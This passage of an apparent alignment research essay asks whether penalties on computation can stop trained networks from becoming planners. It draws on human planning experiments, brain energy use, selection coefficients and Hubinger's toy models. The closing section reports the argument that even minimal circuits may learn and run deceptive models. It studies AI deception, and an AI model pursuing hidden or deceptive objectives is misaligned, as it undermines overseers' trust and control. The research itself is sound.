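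Ho, Abel and colleagues (2020), in *The Efficiency of Human Cognition Reflects Planned Information Processing*, measured thinking time instead. They gave 50 people 50 mazes on a grid of nine squares by nine and recorded how long each person waited before the first move. Their theory is that people choose how much detail to put into each part of a plan. Someone packing for a flight needs to settle how to get to the airport, but can leave the walk from security to the gate for later. In the theory, a plan costs more the further it departs from choosing at random, measured in bits, and the person maximises:

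expected reward − λ × planning cost

Here λ is the penalty on each bit of planning, so a higher λ produces vaguer plans. The predicted amount of planning explained 12% of the variation in thinking time between mazes. Ho and colleagues ran A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, on the same mazes, and the number of squares it examined explained only 0.3%. People seem to have thought longer about mazes in which more detail was useful for the next move, but most of the variation in thinking time had some other source.

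All of these tasks are small, but van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied a game with about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ positions in which play can continue, far too many for anyone to learn one by one. Two players take turns placing tokens on a board of four rows by nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins (van Opheusden, Galbiati and colleagues, 2021, an earlier version of the work). The researchers built a computational model of how people choose moves and checked it against choices, response times and eye movements. They found that players searched deeper as they got better.

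Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, place this result in a long debate about whether experts mostly recognise patterns or mostly look further ahead. Experts searched more in this game, whereas they would be expected to search less if practice simply turned planning into habit. They may also be better at recognising patterns, and this may be what makes a deeper search possible, because a player who evaluates each position quickly can look at more of them in the same time. The researchers also chose a game in which strong play requires looking several moves ahead, so it is the kind of task where planning should matter most.

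Across these experiments, people plan sparingly, and they plan more when there is more to gain. In the earlier illustration, planning takes 10,000 operations per decision and a heuristic takes 100. A system that plans for one decision in a hundred and otherwise uses the heuristic averages 199 operations, about twice what the heuristic uses alone and about a fiftieth of what constant planning uses. A penalty on average computation that is heavy enough to eliminate constant planning could therefore easily leave occasional planning in place, as long as the system can tell with little computation which decisions are worth planning. A penalty on the maximum number of operations would treat constant and occasional planning alike.

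### A few dozen options

Ivan Vendrov, in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), doubted that human thinking is much like search. By search he meant evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best, and he considered a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. In the comments he pointed out that on realistic problems, algorithms such as A* and gradient descent typically evaluate millions of candidates, while a person evaluates "perhaps a few dozen" directly and relies on abstractions and analogies for the rest. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, considers tens of thousands of positions before it moves. Vendrov thought AlphaStar very likely does nothing like this, even though the strategy game it plays, StarCraft, is also very complex.

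Vendrov also thought that search does not explain why humans do so much better than other species. He preferred the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that people succeed because language and imitation let them accumulate knowledge and coordinate across large distances and long periods. On this account, individuals need not be especially good at thinking, and culture is a kind of precomputation. Someone who follows a recipe benefits from the trial and error of earlier cooks without repeating it or comparing the recipe with alternatives.

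John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that the number of candidates is a poor measure of search. He defines a general search process as one that can take a problem from a broad class and return a plan that solves it. Listing the possible actions and evaluating the consequences of each can do this, but he considers it very inefficient. More advanced methods do very little of it, he argues, and by the time a searcher is as capable as a human, it spends most of its effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies.

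He developed this in his own post, *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022). To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, one might first look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento or San Francisco. That is a smaller problem of the same kind, so the same method can solve it. Ten successive turns with two options each give 1,024 possible routes. If the traveller already knows a good halfway point, there are two problems of five turns each, and 32 + 32 = 64 routes to check. A well-organised search may therefore need only a few dozen evaluations. The reduction depends on knowing a good halfway point, however, and that knowledge may be a heuristic or something learned from other people.

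One commenter objected that Wentworth's definition seemed to include lookup tables and every other way to solve a problem. Wentworth answered that it excludes methods that work only on a small number of problems. Vendrov offered Gauss-Jordan elimination as a counterexample. It solves systems of linear equations by direct calculation, without trying candidates, and he found it strange to call that a search. *Searching for Search*, a later post, argues that researchers do not yet know what "search" covers beyond the familiar examples.

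Another commenter agreed that culture matters but thought search matters too, arguing that a bundle of heuristics could not build a printing press or a steam engine unless a long process of evolutionary trial and error had supplied the heuristics. People built steam engines without generations of breeding better steam-engine engineers, which is a good reason to think that natural selection did not precompute the steam engine. This does not show how much planning any single engineer did, because engineers also improved their machines by trial and error and copied what worked. But the possible changes to a steam engine are far too numerous to try at random, so someone had to decide which ones were worth trying.

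By the end, both sides suspected that they were mostly disagreeing about a word. The argument from human planning requires only the modest sense of that word. A person who compares a few dozen courses of action is planning explicitly, and Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer sets no minimum number of candidates. So premise 2 is true if it means only that humans sometimes plan, not that planning explains most of human success.

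The human example shows only that search using little computation survived whatever pressure our ancestors faced to save computation. Human brains don't seem to search through millions of candidates, so the example doesn't show that a search of that size would have survived too. This makes the example more worrying in one respect for anyone who hopes to exclude planners with a penalty on computation. A penalty can easily make 1,024 evaluations not worthwhile and still leave 64 worthwhile, and a planner that compares only a few options can still pursue an objective its designers did not intend, if its abstractions are good enough to make those few the right ones.

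### Planning in rats and crows

The observation selection effect makes evidence from other species especially useful. Daw and colleagues mention two kinds of animal experiment that they regard as showing hallmarks of planning.

In outcome devaluation experiments, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food unattractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill, and give it the lever again without delivering any food. If the rat now presses less, habit cannot be the whole explanation, because nothing bad has ever followed a press. The rat must have some record of what the lever produces. In latent learning experiments, rats first wander around a maze that contains no food. Once an experimenter puts some in it, they soon run straight to the food, so they must have learned the layout before there was any reward for it.

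Both results can be explained with very little search. An animal could store what each action usually leads to and, separately, how much it currently wants that outcome. When the food loses its appeal, the value of pressing the lever would fall at once, without the animal imagining or comparing sequences of events. These stored predictions would be out of date if the maze changed. Blocking a corridor is therefore a stricter test than changing the food, because the animal has to put together a route it has not been using.

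Recordings from rats' brains are more suggestive. The hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, contains cells that each fire when the rat is in a particular place. When a rat pauses at a fork in a maze, these cells sometimes fire in sequence as if the rat were running down one arm and then the other. Daw and colleagues note that the brain might use such activity to simulate the results of an action. But the rat might only be recalling the two arms. The sequences would count as planning only if they also fed into a comparison that decides which way the rat goes.

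The best-known evidence from birds concerns the crow family. Scrub-jays hide food to eat later. Experimenters had jays wake up in one of two rooms, one with breakfast and one without. When the jays unexpectedly got to hide food one evening, they put more of it in the room without breakfast. In other experiments, ravens chose a tool they could use only later and passed up a smaller treat they could have eaten immediately.

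Sceptics have proposed that learned associations are enough to explain these results. The jays might hide food in any room they associate with hunger. The ravens had seen the tool produce a reward in training, so it may have become attractive in itself, much as people in the experiment by Huys and colleagues were attracted to the box that had often led to a gain. Such associations can make an animal act against its own interests. Huys and colleagues give the example of pigeons that keep pecking at a light that predicts food, even when pecking means they get no food on that trial.

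None of these experiments shows an animal comparing long sequences of actions, as people do in four-in-a-row. They show that some animals take account of results one or two steps away. A simple planner would do this, but an animal with a good store of predictions might too. If crows do plan, that would be especially informative, because their last common ancestor with mammals lived more than 300 million years ago. Either planning would have evolved at least twice, or that ancestor already had some capacity for it and both lineages kept it despite the computation it required.

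## How strongly natural selection acted on the cost of thinking

Premise 1, that natural selection penalised thinking in our ancestors, depends on how much energy an ancestor would have saved by planning less. People usually defend the premise by pointing out how much energy the human brain uses, but that figure covers everything a brain does, asleep as well as awake, and planning is only part of it.

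### The energy a brain uses

*Appraising the brain's energy budget* (Raichle and Gusnard, 2002) reports that the brain makes up about 2% of the average adult's body weight but accounts for about 20% of the oxygen the body consumes, and therefore about 20% of the calories it uses. On a diet of 2,000 kilocalories a day, that is 400 kilocalories. The brains of most mammals use only 3% to 4% of resting metabolism, the energy a body uses when inactive, and those of monkeys and apes use about 8%, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*.

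The difference seems to come from the number of neurons. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* presents evidence that a brain's energy use rises in proportion to how many neurons it has. If so, each additional neuron adds a roughly fixed amount to the food an animal needs throughout its life. Primates pack neurons more densely than rodents do, and a human brain has about ten times as many as a rodent brain of the same size would.

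The brain uses a larger share of a child's energy than an adult's. *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (Kuzawa et al., 2014) used existing brain scans to estimate the brain's glucose use from birth to adulthood. At its childhood peak, this use equals 66% of the body's resting metabolism and 43% of the child's daily energy needs. The peak comes at about age five, according to Northwestern University's *The brain consumes half of a child's energy* (2019). An older estimate put the share of resting metabolism at 44% in five-year-olds and 87% in newborns, so the timing of the peak is less certain than its approximate size.

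Kuzawa and colleagues also found that children's bodies grow more slowly when their brains use more glucose. This supports the old idea in anthropology that human children grow slowly partly because their brains leave less energy for the rest of the body. Slow growth matters for natural selection because it delays reproduction and gives a child more years in which they could die before reproducing. Sterling (2018), in *Predictive regulation and human design*, points out that human foragers take about 20 years to produce more food than they eat, whereas a chimpanzee has learned all it needs to feed itself by the age of five.

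Biologists disagree about where the energy for a larger brain comes from. According to the expensive tissue hypothesis, human ancestors could feed larger brains because their guts shrank. Navarrete and colleagues tested this on 100 mammal species, including 23 primates, and found that species with larger brains did not tend to have smaller guts or smaller versions of any other energy-hungry organ, according to *Physical Activity Protects the Human Brain against Metabolic Stress*. They also found that mammals with larger brains tend to have less fat. An animal with less fat has a smaller reserve when food runs short, so this is another way a large brain could reduce the number of descendants.

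All of this is good evidence that natural selection penalised having a large brain, but it doesn't say much about thinking.

### The energy a thought uses

Concentrating on a task adds very little to the brain's energy use. Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025), in *The metabolic costs of cognition*, estimate that goal-directed thought raises the brain's glucose use by about 5% over its resting level. A newer review by Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka (2025), *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap*, gives the same figure as a typical upper limit. Since the brain uses a fifth of the body's energy, a 5% increase in the brain's use raises the body's total by 1%.

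Studies of the whole brain's energy use during mental tasks have found anything from no detectable change to an increase of about 10%. Particular regions may use up to 50% more energy during a task, but regions that are more active when the mind wanders use less at the same time.

Hard thought takes very little additional energy compared with movement. The brain runs on about 17 watts, or 15 kilocalories an hour, and an hour of hard thought adds 0.7 kilocalories, the energy in less than a fifth of a gram of sugar. Walking slowly uses about twice as much energy as lying still, so an hour's stroll takes as much additional energy as about 100 hours of hard thought.

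Physiologists who measured professional chess players during a match found that the players did not use significantly more energy than when sitting at rest. This casts doubt on a popular claim, discussed by Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka, that players burn 6,000 kilocalories a day during tournaments. Players can have very high heart rates, and any weight they lose is more likely due to stress than to calculation.

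Thinking adds so little to the brain's energy use because a brain at rest is still busy. Muscles can relax almost completely, and can use 70 times less oxygen at rest than during intense exercise. Neurons keep firing even without any particular stimulus, and recent work suggests that they have to, because otherwise harmful oxygen compounds build up inside them. A person who gives up on a crossword starts remembering or daydreaming instead, which takes nearly as much energy.

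The brain's constant activity may also be useful. Jamadar and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that a much quieter brain would save energy but respond slowly when a task came along. On this view, much of the energy a brain uses at rest keeps it ready to think.

One exception is that people use the most energy when they learn a completely new skill, though their energy use can fall back to baseline once they have trained. Within a lifetime, then, forming a heuristic may take more energy than planning with existing knowledge, which reverses the usual assumption about stored rules and search. The evidence also comes mostly from humans and laboratory rodents. A reptile can lie still and let its body cool, which slows its neurons, so it might save a substantial amount of energy by exploring and thinking less. No one seems to have tested this directly.

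### A charge for size, not for use

A mutation that made a human ancestor's brain 1% smaller would save about 1% of the brain's energy at every hour of the day, or about 0.2% of the body's. A mutation that left the brain the same size but made its owner plan for an hour less each day would save at most 0.04% of the body's energy, about a fifth as much, if the brain uses 5% more energy in hard thought than at rest. It might save nothing if daydreaming took the place of planning. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka conclude that selection on the structure of the brain was probably much stronger than selection on how eagerly animals use it.

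This distinction affects what the human case implies about machine learning, because the hope that a computation penalty will prevent planning depends on penalising run-time computation. Natural selection imposed something closer to a heavy penalty on brain size and a very light one on brain use. An engineer who penalises the average number of activations per task would penalise each act of planning, and the energy figures suggest that our ancestors faced almost no such penalty.

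The comparison is fairer for an engineer who limits the size of an ordinary network. A network with a fixed number of layers does about the same number of operations on every input, easy or hard, much as a brain uses about the same energy whatever a person is thinking about. Once the network or brain exists, using part of it for planning adds little computation or energy, but leaves less capacity for other uses.

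Some of the energy the brain uses to maintain its circuits should be counted toward planning, because a brain without the necessary circuits could not plan. Jamadar and colleagues report that signalling in the regions that expanded most during human evolution, which support complex abilities such as reading and memory, uses up to 67% more energy than signalling in older regions for sensation and movement. If a lineage stopped planning and the expanded regions shrank, it could save much more than the 5% of extra brain energy that hard thought uses compared with rest. But these regions serve many purposes, and nobody knows what share of their upkeep to assign to planning. If that share were 5% of the brain's total energy use, it would be 1% of the body's, the same as the extra energy used by concentrating hard day and night.

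Natural selection also made computation more efficient instead of removing it. An electrical spike in one membrane channel takes about 2,000 times as much energy as a hormone signal, and Sterling explains that brains have used spikes sparingly since early in their evolution. He adds that the human visual cortex analyses in detail only about 0.1% of the retina, a patch at its centre, which reduces the space and energy the cortex needs about a thousandfold. People move their eyes to point that patch at whatever matters. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka suggest that thinking takes little additional energy now because selection had optimised so much of the brain. If so, this small additional energy use partly results from strong selection in the past and is not evidence that such selection was absent.

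### Time and the feeling of effort

Planning also takes time, and the time spent on a single decision can matter. An animal that stops to think may meet a predator or miss a chance to eat. For situations where speed is essential, nervous systems have reflexes, in which a small pattern of input directly triggers a response.

Time spent deliberating can lose a forager far more food energy than the brain uses to deliberate. Suppose someone who forages for eight hours a day spends five minutes of that time deliberating instead. If food gathered is proportional to time, this loses about 1% of the day's food, or 20 kilocalories out of 2,000. The brain uses only about 0.06 additional kilocalories in those five minutes, roughly 1/300 as much. The loss disappears if the person plans while walking, or by the fire after dark. Selection for saving time would therefore have discouraged deliberation at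 busy or dangerous moments, but not planning in general.

People avoid hard thinking when they can, as though it were costly. One explanation was that self-control uses up glucose, but attempts to replicate the finding that a sugary drink restores performance have failed. Other researchers think the feeling of effort signals that a different activity would be more worthwhile. A third proposal is that long mental work causes a buildup in the prefrontal cortex of glutamate, a chemical that neurons use to signal. Otto and colleagues (2026) conclude that cognitive neuroscientists still don't agree on where the cost of mental effort comes from.

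If the feeling of effort reflects the value of other activities, that suggests natural selection did act on individual thoughts, because they displaced those activities. This would help explain why people in the planning experiments searched sparingly and stopped early. It would also mean that the pressure on our ancestors differed greatly from a penalty on computational operations, because it would have depended on what else they could have been doing and would have been near zero when they had nothing better to do.

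### Animals that economised on neural tissue

The best-known case of an animal losing neural tissue is the Mexican tetra, a small fish with sighted populations in rivers and blind ones in caves. In *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish*, Moran, Softley and Warrant (2015) calculated how much energy the sighted fish use for vision, counting both the eyes and the optic tectum, the brain region that processes what they see. Vision took 15% of resting metabolism in a one-gram fish but 5% in an 8.5-gram fish, because the eyes and brain grow more slowly than the body. Food is scarce in the caves because plants cannot grow in the dark (Science News, *Loss of vision meant energy savings for cavefish*), and eyes are no use for finding it.

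Cavefish could have lost their eyes without selection for blindness, because mutations that damage eyes are harmless in the dark and can accumulate by chance. Cartwright, Schwartz and colleagues (2017), in *The importance of selection in the evolution of blindness in cavefish*, modelled the competition between this process, selection for blindness, and the arrival of sighted fish from the surface, which can breed with the cavefish and bring back working versions of the genes.

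By their formula, if mutations from sight to blindness occur once per million copies of a gene, then without selection the blind version becomes the majority only if fewer than about one adult in a million arrives from the surface each generation. Selection must therefore have helped cause blindness in caves that receive more surface fish than that. They estimated that blind fish of this species must have had an advantage of at least 0.5% in reproductive success for blindness to evolve, and perhaps as much as 50%.

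The advantage blindness needs in order to spread depends on how many sighted fish arrive. In one example, one adult in 100 comes from the surface, and a fish is blind only if it inherits the blind version of a gene from both parents. An advantage of 20% is too small in this case, because the rare blind version is mostly carried by sighted fish with one copy, which get no benefit from it, and incoming genes swamp it. At 30%, the blind version spreads through the cave population. *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life* notes that many other cave species have no sighted relatives nearby to interbreed with, so chance mutation may have had more scope there.

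Saving energy is only one possible reason that cavefish lost their eyes. A change in development that improves their feeding structures also makes their eyes degenerate, so selection might have favoured better feeding, with blindness as a side effect. Cartwright and colleagues mention several lines of evidence against the energy explanation, as well as an analysis of the relevant genes that suggests selection acted directly to reduce the eyes. The case shows that selection can remove neural tissue quickly enough to overcome the effect of immigration, and the energy figures make saving food a plausible reason. But that tissue had become useless to the fish, while planning was still useful to the ancestors of humans, so the survival of planning doesn't mean that selection against energy use was weaker in those ancestors than in the fish.

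Biologists bred some lines of guppies from parents with relatively large brains and others from parents with small ones, and the lines diverged within a few generations. Large-brained females did better on a learning task, but the large-brained lines had smaller guts and produced fewer young. The trade-off with the gut, which Navarrete and colleagues did not find when comparing mammal species, can thus appear within one species. The drop in offspring matters more here because it directly measures how a larger brain reduces reproduction. The fish were selected for brain size, so the experiment does not show how much they thought.

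Fruit flies can store the memory of an unpleasant smell in a lasting form that requires neurons to make new proteins. Starved flies stop doing this, although they still form lasting memories about food. When experimenters stimulated certain neurons to restart the process, starved flies formed the unpleasant memories again but died sooner. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka note other evidence that forming long-term memories can reduce an insect's chance of producing healthy offspring and its survival when food is scarce.

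The flies are the closest of these animals to the case of penalised computation, because they save energy by leaving something undone rather than by having less tissue. However, they skip storage, not search. Selection also preserved the ability, adding a switch that turns it off when energy is short. Hungry mice do something similar on a smaller scale. Neurons in their visual cortex fire as often as before but save energy by controlling their resting electrical state less tightly. A lineage under pressure to save computation may think less often or less precisely without losing the capacity to think.

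### When a cost is too small for selection

Whether natural selection was strong enough to penalise thinking depends on how large the cost of thinking was compared with the role of chance in who leaves descendants. Some people object that selection was too weak to penalise it at all.

The selection coefficient, *s*, is the proportion by which a genetic variant changes its carriers' reproductive success relative to others'. If carriers of a variant leave 998 descendants for every 1,000 that others leave, *s* is −0.002. The cavefish estimates above, at least 0.5% and perhaps 50%, are selection coefficients of 0.005 and 0.5.

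Chance also changes how common a variant is. Some people die in accidents or have many children for reasons unrelated to their genes, and each parent passes on a random half of their genes to each child. Biologists call the resulting random changes genetic drift. Drift is stronger in smaller populations, for the same reason that ten coin tosses are more likely than a thousand to give 70% heads. Effective population size, *Ne*, is the size of an idealised population with as much drift as the real one. It is usually far below the actual number of individuals, because real populations shrink in bad times and some members have many more children than others.

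A standard formula combines selection and drift. If one person in a population of effective size *Ne* acquires a new variant, and each copy changes reproductive success by *s*, the chance that the variant eventually spreads to everyone is approximately:

P = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4 × Ne × s))

This formula assumes the actual population size equals the effective size. When *s* is close to zero, it gives 1/(2*Ne*), because each of the 2*Ne* copies of a gene in the population is equally likely to become the ancestor of all later copies. When |*s*| is much smaller than 1/(2*Ne*), the chance is almost the same as for a variant with no effect, and biologists call the variant effectively neutral.

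The usual estimate of *Ne* for humans, about 10,000, comes from genetic diversity. Two copies of the human genome differ at roughly one letter in 1,000, and theory predicts that this fraction equals 4 × *Ne* × the mutation rate. With a mutation rate of 2.5 per 100 million letters per generation, *Ne* is 10,000. Direct comparisons of parents with their children give a rate about half as high, which would make *Ne* about 20,000. With *Ne* at 10,000, the threshold 1/(2*Ne*) is 0.00005, a difference of one descendant in 20,000.

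Suppose a variant makes people plan more and raises their brains' energy use by 1%. Since the brain uses 20% of the body's energy, they need 0.2% more food. If reproductive success falls in proportion, *s* is −0.002, which is 40 times the threshold in size. The formula gives the variant a chance of less than one in 10³⁷ of spreading to everyone, compared with one in 20,000 for a neutral variant. Unless the planning brings some benefit, selection will keep the variant out.

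If the cost is a thousand times smaller, *s* is −0.000002 and the variant's chance is 96% of a neutral variant's, so selection makes almost no difference. At the threshold itself, a harmful variant still has about a third of a neutral variant's chance, so the threshold marks the middle of a gradual change.

The 1% figure is more concrete if we translate it into hours. At 5% more energy than rest, someone would have to think hard for about five additional hours every day to raise their brain's energy use by 1%. The same arithmetic gives a selection coefficient for shorter periods:

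| Additional use | Additional energy for the body | *s*, if fitness falls in proportion | Size relative to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% more neurons | 0.2% | −0.002 | 40 times |
| Five hours of hard thought a day | 0.2% | −0.002 | 40 times |
| Half an hour a day | 0.02% | −0.0002 | 4 times |
| Seven minutes a day | 0.005% | −0.00005 | equal |
| 17 seconds a day | 0.0002% | −0.000002 | 1/25 |

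On these assumptions, selection could act on a tendency to spend an extra half hour a day in hard thought, but not on a tendency to spend a few extra seconds on one decision. Scaling down the row for neurons in the same way puts the threshold at about 20 million of the human brain's roughly 86 billion neurons. Selection on energy alone would barely affect a variant that added a circuit of one million neurons.

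### Is fitness proportional to energy?

No one has measured whether reproductive success fell in proportion to energy use among human ancestors. Assuming that it did is convenient, but there are reasons to think the true effect could have been larger or smaller.

The example may exaggerate the cost of thinking. In it, 0.2% of a 2,000-kilocalorie diet is 4 kilocalories, about one gram of sugar a day. In a good season, someone could eat that much more with no effect on how many children they raised. Mammals can also offset extra energy use by using less elsewhere. Hunter-gatherers use about as much energy each day as office workers, although they are far more active, probably because their bodies use less energy on reproduction, immune defence and small movements such as fidgeting. Using less on reproduction or immunity reduces fitness, but fidgeting a little less probably does not.

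The proportional estimate may also understate how much the extra energy use reduces reproduction. Most of the energy an animal uses goes to staying alive, and only the rest is available for reproduction. If a mother had 10% of her energy to spare for pregnancy and nursing, and the additional 0.2% came entirely out of that, she would lose 2% of what she could put into children, ten times as much as in the proportional case. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* describes a similar model, in which genes control how much energy goes at each age to building the brain, the reproductive tissue and the rest of the body. Brains also take about twice as large a share of energy in childhood as in adulthood. Famines concentrate the effect, since a few kilocalories a day can matter a great deal to a starving child but hardly at all to a well-fed one.

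The conclusion about brain size would hold even if a 1% larger brain had only a tenth of the effect that the proportional assumption gives, since *s* would then be −0.0002, still four times the threshold. The table's figures for thinking are less certain because they also depend on the assumption that a person who isn't planning rests at the baseline level. If one kind of thought replaces another, as with the crossword, the energy saved may be close to zero for five hours as well as for 17 seconds.

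Even where selection could act, it spreads energy-saving variants slowly. A new variant that saves enough energy to give *s* a value of +0.002 has a 0.4% chance of spreading to everyone. This is 80 times the chance of a neutral variant, but the rest are still lost by chance. One that survives needs about 4,600 generations, or more than 100,000 years, to go from 1% of the population to 99%, and its advantage has to last that whole time. Selection is far more reliable at keeping out wasteful new variants than at spreading economical ones.

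Selection also acts on a variant's net effect. A variant whose energy use lowers reproductive success by 0.002, or one surviving child in every 500, still spreads if the planning it produces raises reproductive success by more than that. So planning can persist either because its energy use has too small an effect for selection to act on or because its benefits outweigh that effect. Only the second case is evidence about whether planning persists when selection acts against its energy use.

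Natural selection could clearly act on the energy use of the human brain as a whole. The brain's share of resting metabolism is more than twice as large in humans as in other monkeys and apes. That difference is thousands of times larger than the threshold for selection to act, so it must have brought some benefit that outweighed the extra energy use. Selection could also have reduced the energy spent maintaining large brain regions, or removed any habit of deliberating for minutes when there was food to gather. But it could not have removed a few seconds of deliberation, or a planning circuit of a million neurons, for the energy savings alone.

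Psychologists find a sparing kind of planning in people, in which someone compares a few dozen options and stops early. For any single decision, that much search falls well below the threshold. If it runs on circuits that the brain maintains for other purposes, natural selection would not have removed it because of the energy it used, so it is not an example of planning that survived despite an energy penalty.

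Fruit flies have an effective population size of around a million, which puts the threshold at 0.0000005, a hundred times lower than for humans. Selection can therefore act on much smaller amounts of wasted energy in a fly than in a person. Clear evidence of explicit planning in an animal with such a large population would be a better test than human planning of whether planning persists when every use is penalized.

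## When planning repays its cost, in ancestral life and in training

The computation that planning requires will prevent planning only if its disadvantages outweigh planning's benefits. This is true whether both are measured in descendants, as in natural selection, or in loss, as with a base optimizer. So whether humans are a good guide to trained networks depends on how much planning helped our ancestors, and whether it would help a network as much.

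### Who does the work

In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues offered a toy model of when planning pays. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of policies still under consideration, so ten bits narrow 1,024 policies down to one. The model has four ingredients:

- *N* is the number of different instances in the environment, such as different mazes or opponents. Each needs a completely different policy.
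- *P* is the total number of bits the base optimizer can apply, which is roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- *x* is the number of bits the learned system applies for itself each time it meets an instance. A system with *x* = 0 only follows stored heuristics.
- *f*(*x*) is the number of bits the base optimizer has to use to produce a system capable of *x* bits of search.

After building the search, the base optimizer has *P* − *f*(*x*) bits left for tuning heuristics. It has to spread these over all *N* instances, so each instance gets (*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N*. The system's own *x* bits go entirely to the instance in front of it. The total for each instance is:

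(P − f(x))/N + x

In the model, the base optimizer chooses the *x* that maximizes this total while keeping *f*(*x*) no greater than *P*. As the environment becomes more varied, each situation gets less tuning but no less search.

Suppose each bit of search takes ten bits to build, so that *f*(*x*) = 10*x*. The total is then *P*/*N* + *x*(1 − 10/*N*), which grows with *x* only when *N* is more than 10. If *P* = 1,000 and there are five instances, a system that never searches gets 200 bits per instance, and one that applies 50 bits of search gets 150. With 100 instances, the first system gets 10 bits per instance and the second gets 55.

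This version gives an all-or-nothing answer because *f* is a straight line. If each additional bit of search is harder to build than the last, the best amount of search rises gradually with *N*. With *f*(*x*) = *x*², for example, it is *N*/2 bits, as long as *P* is large enough to build that much search.

Hubinger and colleagues warn that the model makes many questionable assumptions. One is that a searcher is equally hard to build however varied the environment is, because search is a general method. Another is that a heuristic learned on one instance is useless on the rest, but real instances usually have a lot in common. A thousand mazes that can all be solved by keeping a hand on the left wall count as one instance in this model. Hubinger and colleagues also concede that *N* is vague, because an environment can be divided into instances at many levels.

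The threshold of 10 does not depend on *P* because each additional bit in the model is always as useful as the one before. More training therefore does not favor heuristics over search. Tic-tac-toe is a counterexample, since search adds nothing to rules that already play perfectly.

Suppose instead that 20 bits are enough for perfect behaviour on any instance. With *P* = 1,000 and 50 instances, the base optimizer can store a perfect policy for each one, and planning adds nothing. With 100 instances, it can give each heuristic only 10 bits, and the system needs about 11 bits of its own search to reach 20. Enough optimization in advance can therefore make planning pointless, but only if it grows as fast as the variety of situations.

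### Adding a charge for search

The 2019 model has no penalty on run-time computation. Hubinger and colleagues discuss time penalties separately and without equations, so the following extension is not theirs. Suppose the system loses λ bits' worth of performance for every bit of search it does. With *f*(*x*) = 10*x*, the total becomes:

(P − 10x)/N + x − λx = P/N + x(1 − λ − 10/N)

Search now pays only when *N* is greater than 10/(1 − λ).

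| Charge per bit of search (λ) | Planning pays when *N* is more than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 |
| 1 or more | never |

A penalty that cancels half the benefit of search only doubles the number of kinds of instance needed to produce a planner. At λ = 0.9, a base optimizer that trains on 50 kinds of instance produces a bundle of heuristics, and one that trains on 500 kinds produces a planner. Engineers who tested a penalty on narrow tasks and found no planning could therefore get a planner later if they broadened the training and kept the same penalty. Variety stops mattering only at λ = 1, where the penalty cancels the whole benefit of search.

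Our ancestors were probably near the top of this table, because most of the burden came from having a large brain and very little from each use of it. Human planning is some evidence that the benefits of search can outweigh a fixed burden in a varied environment, but it is very little evidence about the case where λ = 0.9.

Engineers are also unlikely to penalize a system by the bit. A penalty on operations grows with the number of candidates the system evaluates, and a system that tries candidates one at a time needs about 2^*x* of them to get *x* bits. If the penalty is *c* bits per candidate, the total is *P*/*N* + *x*(1 − 10/*N*) − *c* × 2^*x*. With *N* = 100, the best number of candidates is about 1,300 when *c* is 0.001, 130 when *c* is 0.01, and 13 when *c* is 0.1. It falls to one, meaning no search, only when *c* reaches about 1.3.

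So a hundredfold rise in the price removes 99% of the candidates but leaves more than a third of the bits, because the first few comparisons contribute the most. Someone running such a network would see its computation fall sharply and might conclude that it had stopped planning. People limit their planning in much the same way, by comparing a few options and stopping early.

### A price or a hard cap

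A penalty on computation lets a system use any amount, as long as the benefit outweighs the penalty. A cap sets a maximum, with no penalty for computation below it. In a footnote to their model, Hubinger and colleagues note that *x* has such a maximum because a learned system has limited computing power.

The two restrictions affect important decisions differently. With a penalty on each unit of computation, a system can still evaluate 1,000 candidates for the one decision in a million that justifies it. A cap of 13 candidates prevents that, but it doesn't discourage the system from evaluating 13 candidates for every trivial decision. A cap rules out planning altogether only if a small amount of planning is not worthwhile.

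That could happen if search needs a lot of machinery before it produces anything. Suppose the base optimizer must use 500 bits to build the basic parts of a search, then ten more for each bit of search. With 100 instances, the basic parts use five bits per instance, and each bit of search gains a net 0.9 bits per instance. Planning is then worthwhile only above about 5.6 bits of search, or 47 candidates, so a cap of 40 candidates would prevent it.

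Most neural networks train under a cap on computation. In *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, Vendrov describes deep learning as a way of setting the parameters of a computation with, say, at most 50 serial steps, 100 million multiply-adds per step and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Gradient descent does not reward the network for leaving any of this unused. But capacity used for search is unavailable for heuristics, which has the effect of a penalty on search. If the computation needed for one bit of search could instead gain 0.8 bits through better heuristics, the effective λ for search is 0.8, even though the loss contains no explicit penalty.

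Vendrov concluded that gradient descent will usually produce heuristics rather than search. He made an exception for tasks with few regularities, such as randomised mazes, where heuristics help little and a network therefore gives up little by searching. On this view, how much the same network gives up by searching varies from task to task, and developers do not set it.

### The smallest circuit for many tasks

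Penalties and caps on computation still allow some of it. Christiano asked about the harshest possible pressure, which keeps only the minimal circuit, the one that solves a problem with the fewest gates. Hubinger argues in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that even this circuit may have to learn or search if the tasks are diverse enough.

He considers tasks such as "classify this image according to this training data". One way to solve many such tasks is to store a finished classifier for each. Another is to build a learner, which takes the training data for the task at hand, finds a suitable classifier and runs it. Suppose each stored classifier takes 20,000 gates and a learner takes ten million. Storage needs fewer gates if there are fewer than 500 tasks. The learner needs fewer if there are more than 500, because its size stays the same as tasks are added.

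Hubinger then merges the tasks into one, which begins by drawing one of the original tasks at random and then uses that task's actions and rewards. A circuit's expected score on the merged task is its average score over the originals, so the smallest circuit that reaches a given score on the merged task is also the smallest that reaches that average on the originals. If that circuit is a learner that finds and runs a deceptive model on even one of the original tasks, then the smallest circuit for the merged task behaves deceptively.

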